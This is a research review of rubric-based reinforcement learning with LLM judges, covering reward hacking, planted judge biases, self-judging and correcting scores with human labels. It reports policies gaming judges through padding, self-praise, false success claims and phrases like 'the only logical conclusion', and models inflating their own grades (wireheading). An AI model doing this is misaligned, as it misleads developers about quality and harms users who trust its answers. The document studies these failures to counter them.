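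Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested directly whether credit depends on content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's figure by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. Some of the original answers probably earned credit by mistake and had no such content to delete.

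In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it. Fan and Yoon trained their models on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, so physician-written criteria don't prevent this problem.

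### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers to 500 medical prompts from the untrained model and the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not.

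They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it could mislead or ramble.

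The policy improved most where improvement was easy. It met 60% of the safety-disclaimer criteria, up from 26%, and 34% of the criteria requiring a specific factual statement, up from 21%. Its score on criteria about correctness and things to avoid fell from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The longer answers also contained more false claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to make more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01). The policy seems to have added errors mainly by making more claims, which is still bad for a patient who acts on a false one.

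These findings have several limits:

- The panel consists of models. On a measure of agreement with medical and science experts that runs from 0 to 100, its members scored 79 to 81, and the strong training judge scored 80. When that judge and the panel disagree, the panel isn't clearly right, so some of the credits counted as exploitation may be correct.
- The experts graded answers from GPT-4 models. Nobody checked the panel against people on answers from the trained policies.
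- The judges without a rubric still had instructions. Their prompt told them to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. That is sensible advice, but it favours the untrained model's style.
- The reversal was much milder on HealthBench prompts. Where both comparisons produced a winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model 57% of the time.
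- Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy per setting, and their evidence on the cause is correlational. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more weight on things to avoid.

### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes another cause: when a program adds up the marks, a policy can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. The paper tests this with three runs per setting.

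The study trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on RubricHub's medical prompts. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which cover matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case.

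Even before training, the reward favored mentioning relevant items over giving sound recommendations. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower it.

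They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the marks were combined:

| Training reward | Score on consensus criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Related criteria grouped, with credit only if all are met | 34.9 |
| One grade for the whole list | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and using a single grade recovered slightly more. Halving the length limit recovered almost nothing, so long answers are probably more a result of the problem than a cause of it.

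This is better evidence about causes than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations, but it doesn't rule out missing criteria as a cause. Most of the loss remained under every reward tested, and according to the study, no criterion forbade burying the key advice or recommending a needless test. Both faults can operate together, since the rubric doesn't penalise padding and the summed score rewards it.

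The result also means that splitting a compound criterion into single claims has a drawback. Splitting stops the judge from giving full credit when a response meets only half of the criterion, but it also creates more small items that the policy can earn credit for. One solution is to have the judge mark each claim separately and give credit only when the whole group passes.

The damage depends on the task. The same kind of training improved writing, where two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's work in at least 98% of comparisons. In science, one of these judges almost always preferred the trained model, while the other preferred the untrained one 90% of the time.

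### Planting a bias to time the hacking

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. In their system, called CHERRL, one judge scores the answer by the rubric and a second looks only for a chosen feature:

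reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The policy is trained only on the total, but the researchers can track both parts. They planted preferences for particular words, blessings, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. They tested each preference on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

They define the start of hacking as the point when the total reward has diverged from the rubric score and the feature has become common among top-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the training step that came up most often as the start.

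Six of the eight runs showed hacking, and it started anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and calculated how closely each feature was tied to good answers:

odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature / odds that a poor answer has it

If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain a blessing, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

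| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy found a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforces such a feature along with the quality it accompanies. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the unbiased part of the reward initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to prove this explanation, although the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. If this explanation is right, length and tidy formatting should be among the first features a policy exploits, because good answers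 often have both.

Once the policy had found a bias, how fast the feature spread depended on how easily the policy could produce it. When asked directly, the untrained model included the chosen words every time but produced the three-part format in only 66% of attempts. The format also spread much more slowly than the other features, even with a bonus of 1.0.

The two runs without hacking involved blessings in instruction tasks and the three-part format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely wrote either, so training had little to reinforce. Longer training might have changed that.

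Even a trivial bias in the reward made training less effective. Training with the rubric alone raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose to only 44.4 when the reward also favoured particular words, and to 43.2 when it favoured blessings. When the reward favoured self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

Real judges have many biases at once, and these may be subtler than a fixed bonus for one feature. But self-praise does occur outside controlled experiments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that predict how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions, describes a policy that added phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. In response, its developers hid the policy's reasoning from the judge, required exact matches where the right output was predictable, and based a tenth of the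 reward on programs that check correctness. They don't report how much each change helped.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs without seeing the two parts of the reward. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed and tests it. The better version of the agent dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each checkpoint separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this test doesn't show how often the agent would raise false alarms.

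### Better judges and stricter questions

In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, using a stronger judge cut the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the seven-point scale in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the best of the four runs, the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric. A strong judge also costs much more, and training needs a grade for every sampled answer.

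A developer can have the same judge grade more strictly. Fan and Yoon's judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest score is used. Removing these checks, along with a similar limit on the whole answer's score, lowered results by 1.2 points on hard HealthBench questions and 2.6 points on questions about dental X-rays. Each figure comes from a single run.

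The evidence that negative criteria remedy omissions is weak. Gunjal and colleagues' policies scored the same with and without criteria for common mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave each group of criteria a "failure clause", a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. Before training, the clauses meant that recommending a needless test lowered a response's score by 5.8 points. After training, policies scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria with the clauses and 34.5 without them, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

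Negative criteria also cover only the faults somebody thought of. *RubricArmor* finds some faults before training by having a model write answers that cheat the rubric. Developers could combine this method with any remedy used during training.

### Dropping criteria at random

If a bulleted summary always satisfies the criterion "is well organised", a policy can learn to add one to every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step. Several of the researchers work at Scale AI, including Yunzhong He, who also co-wrote the May study.

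The same reduced rubric must apply to all the answers to a prompt, because GRPO compares them with one another. The judge still marks every criterion, so the method needs no extra judge calls. Apart from the effect of GRPO's rescaling, dropping criteria doesn't change, on average, which answers score higher. It does add noise, most of all for an answer whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. An answer that is better on many criteria still scores higher whichever ones remain.

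The team trained Qwen models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test questions. Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy trained without dropout peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The table shows Claude's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

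| Policy | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8B | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropping 30% to 50% of the rubric generally worked best. At 60%, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy scored 27.7%, slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers led to an even lower score of 27.0%.

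The medical gains are fragile. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and the second run scored 23.1%, almost the same as with no dropout. The largest medical gain in the table may therefore be due to chance. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Some criteria are near-copies of each other, so if one is dropped, the other still rewards the same trick. With independent 50% dropout, both copies are dropped about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group together. This raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from the same 4-billion-parameter medical policy, but in the earlier pair of runs the grouped version scored 1.1 points lower.

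Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science policy peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53% by step 600. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have given a much better model. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. It can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Because Claude also used rubrics to grade the answers, the experiment doesn't show whether people would like them more.

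### Changing the rubric as the policy changes

A fixed rubric can become outdated, so some methods described earlier, such as those of Rezaei and colleagues and Ding and colleagues, update the rubric during training.

Fan and Yoon measured what updating the rubric during training contributes. After each stage of training, their method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. It also rewrites vague criteria, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a new wording only if the judge then agrees more with a reference panel on separate answers and a second check shows that the requirement hasn't changed. These two checks keep the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does.

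Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered a 4-billion-parameter policy's score by 3.2 points on hard HealthBench questions and 4.4 points on dental X-rays. When Fan and Yoon trained a new policy on the finished rubric from the start, it achieved only 5% of the full method's gain on HealthBench and 21% on the X-rays. They conclude that the order of the updates matters because each revision targets the policy's current mistakes.

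That may be true, but other results in the same study are a reason for caution. The policy trained on the finished rubric scored 9.0% on HealthBench, less than the 10.6% from ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. The full method reached 13.0%, while a variant of GRPO with no rubric updates reached 13.3%. With one run per setting, it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from updating the rubric.

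### Knowing when to stop

If a policy improves and then gets worse, the simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint. A reference panel can identify that checkpoint, but it has to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. The training score can't be used instead, because it usually keeps rising even as the policy gets worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the "self-internalization gap", which needs no judge. It measures how close the policy has come to writing unprompted the way it writes when it can see the rubric:

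1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each word or word fragment in those answers while it can see the rubric.
3. Remove the rubric from the prompt and calculate the probabilities for the same answers again.
4. Subtract the average log-probability with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned more of the rubric's criteria. Answers written with access to the rubric make a good target, since even the untrained medical model scored 75% with the panel when given the criteria. No checkpoint of the policy trained with the weak judge scored above 38% without them.

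In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the gap levelled off or reversed midway through training, while the training score was still climbing. Across three sizes of medical policy, the checkpoint with the best gap had a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the highest, while the checkpoint chosen by training score was between 0.45 and 1.81 points below. The gap is an accurate signal of when to stop, but stopping on time brought only a small benefit in these runs.

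A developer can't use the gap to detect that something is missing from the rubric, because the gap's target is an answer written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving almost to the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers.

Training can also be stopped too late. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical policies and tested them during training, their score on the physicians' consensus criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented this drop only when it was so strong that the policy learned little.

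## Training a model on its own verdicts

Using a policy as its own judge requires no second model, and its grading may improve as training goes on. But its grading errors, including any preference for its own outputs, feed back into training. It isn't obvious that a model can learn anything this way, since its grades contain no information that it didn't already have.

### Judging can be easier than answering

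The usual argument for training a model on its own verdicts is that people can often tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. If a model can do the same, it can write several answers, pick the best and learn to produce more like it.

Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction. A Qwen3 model wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair and chose the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to an ordinary one more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. Training on the model's own comparisons also helped larger models more. The trained model beat its starting version 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% of the time at 14 billion.

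The advantage can be short-lived. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the model's stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, so the full method keeps adding new criteria.

When judging means finding an error in an argument, it may also be no easier than answering. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a model's ability to judge closely follows its ability to reason, especially in mathematics and coding. A model is therefore likely to judge poorly on the problems it most needs to learn from.

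### From self-rewarding to self-written rubrics

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the policy scores its own answers one at a time. According to Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) in *J-Zero*, the policy then trains on a pair of answers to each prompt, with the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They warn that this can reinforce the judge's existing biases.

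Later systems differ in whether the judge changes during training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) and a self-judging baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) both use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient, but also from learning to recognise better answers.

Large developers have adopted self-grading for tasks that a program can't check. In 2024, DeepSeek used its model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%.

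The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more elaborate system, in which Kimi K2 compares its own answers in pairs using three sets of rubrics: one for the developer's general values, one meant to prevent reward hacking, and one that people wrote for particular kinds of request. The model first learns to judge from existing preference data. During training, it also keeps learning to judge from tasks with checkable answers, which is meant to make its judgments more reliable on creative writing and other subjective tasks.

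*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops separate scalar reward models for hard-to-check tasks. The policy is also the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to generate and to judge at the same time, using rubrics and a small set of human annotations. It isn't possible to tell from either model's overall performance how much self-grading contributed, because each went through many other kinds of training.

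Some systems also write their own criteria. Li and colleagues' EvoLM writes each rubric before any answer exists. Its trained rubric writer agreed with physicians' HealthBench rubrics on 58.4% of answer pairs, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1 and about 50% for guessing.

Researchers have proposed two remedies for the risk that a policy will write trivial criteria. *Think-with-Rubrics* adds a second reward based on a rubric from outside the policy. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) counts a criterion only if meeting it correlates with reaching the correct final answer across several attempts at a problem, which excludes any criterion that every attempt meets. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, also keeps an outcome reward and uses self-judging to choose between lines of reasoning with the same outcome.

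### Learning to grade proofs

The clearest success is in mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that an untrained model tended to call its own proof correct even when a separate judge could easily find flaws. They therefore taught the model to grade before they relied on its grades:

1. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The judge learned to match those scores.
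2. A judge can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the reason. Experts therefore also rated the judge's criticisms, and a second judge learned from these ratings to check whether the alleged errors were real.
3. The policy then learned to write a proof and grade it. The trained judge scored the proof, and the policy earned extra reward for an accurate self-assessment.

Apart from a check on formatting, the reward was:

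reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the self-criticism

If the proof has a fatal flaw and scores 0, the policy receives a reward of 0.24 for grading it 0 and explaining the flaw perfectly, but no reward for grading it 1. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives the full 1.00, so the policy does best by finding and fixing flaws rather than raising its own grade.

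As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the judge review each new proof many times, and the second judge checked any errors it reported. If the second judge confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores replaced human ones entirely.

The finished model both wrote and graded its proofs. With a lot of computing time per problem, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading.

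### Zero data

J-Zero starts with no training tasks or answers. One model invents hard tasks, a second answers them, and a judge scores the answers. Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers rather than on its own scores. In each pair, one answer should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should beat one written in a single attempt.

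The method beat its baselines by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on other tasks. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the baselines got worse after two. But the assumption about which answer is better won't always hold, and if assembled answers tend to be longer, the judge may learn to favour length. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made reward model, so it isn't built from zero data.

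### Wrong answers that become more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that self-grading can fail badly. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its reasoning mode switched off, answered grade-school mathematics problems, giving only a final answer and a brief trace. It then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. A held-out check compared the final answers with the known solutions.

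After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge passed had risen from 72% to 94%, but accuracy had stayed at about 20%. The difference between the two is the judge-truth gap. It depends on the false-positive rate and on the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge fails. The judge passes some correct answers and some wrong ones:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

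Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was about 0.036:

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507

After training, in the run for which Zhou gives detailed error rates, the false-positive rate was 0.906 and the false-negative rate about 0.035. With the average accuracy of 0.202, the gap comes to:

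gap = 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.723 − 0.007 = 0.716

The average over three runs was slightly higher, at 0.735. Nearly all of the growth comes from the false-positive rate.

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Even a judge that passes everything has a pass rate of only 1, and the correct answers among those passes aren't errors. This limit is a matter of arithmetic, so no experiment could have broken it. What Zhou's experiments add is how close training comes to the limit:

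| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B, mathematics, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

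The results are much milder when the model can reason, mainly because it gives fewer wrong answers for the judge to pass. The judge still passed more than half of the wrong answers that remained. Reasoning doesn't help much if the task is too hard. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that could reason freely got only 30% right, and its judgments were already 27.5 points too generous before any training.

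Two further tests support Zhou's explanation that the wrong answers became more persuasive. A frozen copy of the original judge also passed more of the new wrong answers (89%, up from 65%), so the judge hadn't simply become more lenient. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the judge didn't become more lenient.

But accuracy rose by only three percentage points in that second test. With reasoning switched off, the policy apparently had little room to become more accurate, so persuading the judge was almost the only way to earn more reward. The 73.5-point gap is therefore close to a worst case. The effect appeared in only three of five runs when Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge.

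### Why a panel doesn't solve the problem

Zhou also had judges from three model families grade the answers, and passed an answer only if all three accepted it. This panel passed 44% of wrong answers before training. After training, it passed an average of 65% over three runs, and 55% in the run with the smallest effect.

In that run, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges separately passed 90.6%, 56.8% and 91.8% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed:

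0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.47

Shared errors on particular answers therefore explain only the difference between 47% and 55%. The larger problem is that training against the Qwen judge also made the other two judges more likely to accept wrong answers. If all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, making a wrong answer look more plausible can lead the whole panel to accept it, whatever the voting rule.

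Training with the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel passed from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also passed more wrong answers, 85%, up from 56%.

### Answering before judging

Telling the judge to work out the answer itself and reject anything doubtful didn't help much, as it still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. That test had only about 100 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one wrong answer accepted. But on the full set of 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer did equally well, and it still accepted 97% of correct answers.

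The method works because an independent judge passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. This gives a second limit:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most about 7%. Under the first instruction it was 71.9%, about ten times that, which suggests that the policy's answer influenced the judge's own solution. Developers can run the same comparison on any judge that is supposed to solve problems independently.

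When Zhou based the reward on the judge's independent solutions, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers during two rounds of training. This stopped the scores from becoming inflated, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics again stayed flat.

The experiment also gave the judge an unusual advantage over the policy, which had to answer without reasoning. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy. In ordinary training, a policy often fails because the model can't solve the problem, so the judge can't either. Zhou's programming tests included such a judge. Each judge picked from 16 programs, and Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge passed its pick and how often the pick worked. When the judges committed to a solution first, the gap fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but rose from 58.8 to 63.7 for a 1.7-billion-parameter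 judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

### Tasks with no single answer

Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work. The remedy doesn't transfer to them directly because it relies on an exact match between two answers. A judge can write its own essay before reading the policy's, but if it accepts only similar essays, it will fail good ones that take a different approach. If it decides for itself whether a different essay is equally good, it is back to judging how convincing the essay looks.

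Some parts of an open-ended answer have a definite value. For the bicarbonate question, a judge could commit to a dose before reading the answer, but this would help only if that dose were correct.

A judge could also commit to a rubric, as EvoLM's rubric writer does. A persuasive answer then can't change the criteria, but it can still persuade the judge that it meets them. No one has shown that committing to a rubric protects nearly as well as committing to a number.

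### A few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had more success with the same kind of mathematics problem. Their 4-billion-parameter policy wrote out its reasoning. They then gave the solution to the current version of the same model and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

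Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly matching that of a policy trained on the known answers. Unlike Zhou's policy, this one had plenty of room to improve, and each gain in accuracy left fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept.

That protection didn't last when Rentschler and Roberts kept training. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with repeated answers and empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer." Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

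Showing the judge the correct answer on a small share of training prompts did prevent it. Accuracy stayed stable with answers on 10% of prompts and fell only slightly with answers on 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these prompts anchor what the judge treats as correct. Another possible reason is that an empty phrase earns no reward when the judge can see that the answer is wrong, which makes it a less reliable strategy across all prompts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and 1% may not be enough for tasks where mistakes are more varied than wrong numbers.

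They also tried training for a less exact quality, faithfulness to a given text even when the text contradicts common knowledge. Training on known answers alone raised accuracy on a separate test of faithfulness from 28.2% to 61.8%. Adding the model's own verdicts on whether the text supported its answers raised it to 70.4%, but accuracy on ordinary reading questions was lower (57.0%, compared with 62.1%). Self-judging therefore helped when added to known answers, at least for a property that the judge could check against a text.

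### When the grade is the reward

In the studies above, the policy has to persuade a judge. If the policy instead writes its own grade and training rewards that grade directly, it can give a poor answer full marks. This is a form of wireheading, in which a system interferes with the measurement of its reward instead of doing the task.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, separated the effect of grading oneself from the effect of being paid for the grade. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in three ways:

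| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure |
| Honest | Yes | The outside measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in the source of the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, the self-grade exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 on a 0-to-1 scale when the self-grade determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when it didn't. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama-3.1-8B earned almost the maximum reward, but its summaries received an outside score of about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition.

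Grade inflation was lower on tasks with clear answers, at about 0.20 for deciding whether a film review was positive. A model can learn a task and still inflate its grades. Mistral-7B did both in arithmetic, where it reached 75% accuracy.

The figure of 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. The outside measure, ROUGE, counts how many words a summary shares with a reference, so even a good summary can score far below 1. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence, because both use the same measure. The models are also small, and each run lasted only 500 rounds.

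Developers should keep a model's self-grade out of the reward, or reward it only for accuracy, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does. Neither step prevents the model from learning to write answers that fool a judge.

### What the successful systems took from outside

None of the systems that worked relied only on a model's opinion of its own answers. The outside information was sometimes a small part of training, and sometimes it came in before training began:

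| System | Outside information |
|---|---|
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Preference data, human-written rubrics and tasks with checkable answers |
| Shao and colleagues | Experts' scores for proofs and for the judge's criticisms |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rubric-guided data and a small set of human annotations |
| Chu and colleagues | A ready-made reward model and assumptions about which answers are better |
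| Li and colleagues | About 271,000 existing prompts, a frozen judge and the assumption that later answers are better |
| Motwani and colleagues | Criteria chosen by people |
| *Think-with-Rubrics* | A separate rubric |
| *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* | Correct final answers |
| *AudioRSI* | A reward for the outcome |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Correct answers on 1% or 10% of prompts |

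The closest thing to an exception is the early stage of Rentschler and Roberts' training, when accuracy tripled even though the reward didn't use known correct answers. Even then, they needed known answers to see when accuracy had begun to fall, because the model's own score was still rising.

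## Correcting and monitoring scores with a small human-labelled sample

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, but developers can have people grade a few hundred answers and use those grades to correct a judge's scores on many thousands. The correction works only if the human-graded answers include the kind the policy produces now.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a policy's answers. To estimate how many are really good, a developer needs the judge's false-positive rate and its true-positive rate (the share of good answers that it passes), both measured on answers that people have also graded. Then:

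true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

With a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, the estimate is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 0.77. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The size of the correction depends on the observed rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model correctly identified 87.1% of true matches and wrongly labelled 3.2% of non-matching pairs as matches. With those error rates, an observed match rate of 20% needs almost no correction, but an observed rate of 5% is corrected to about 2%.

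Error rates estimated from a small sample are uncertain too. The judge's 80% pass rate on 1,000 answers has a margin of error of 2.5 points, but that margin leaves out this uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes it. If people have graded 100 good and 100 bad answers, the corrected 77% pass rate has a margin of about seven points.

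If a developer ignored the judge and had people grade 200 random answers, the margin of error would be about six points, so the judge adds nothing here. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time for this correction to beat human grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

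### Error rates go out of date

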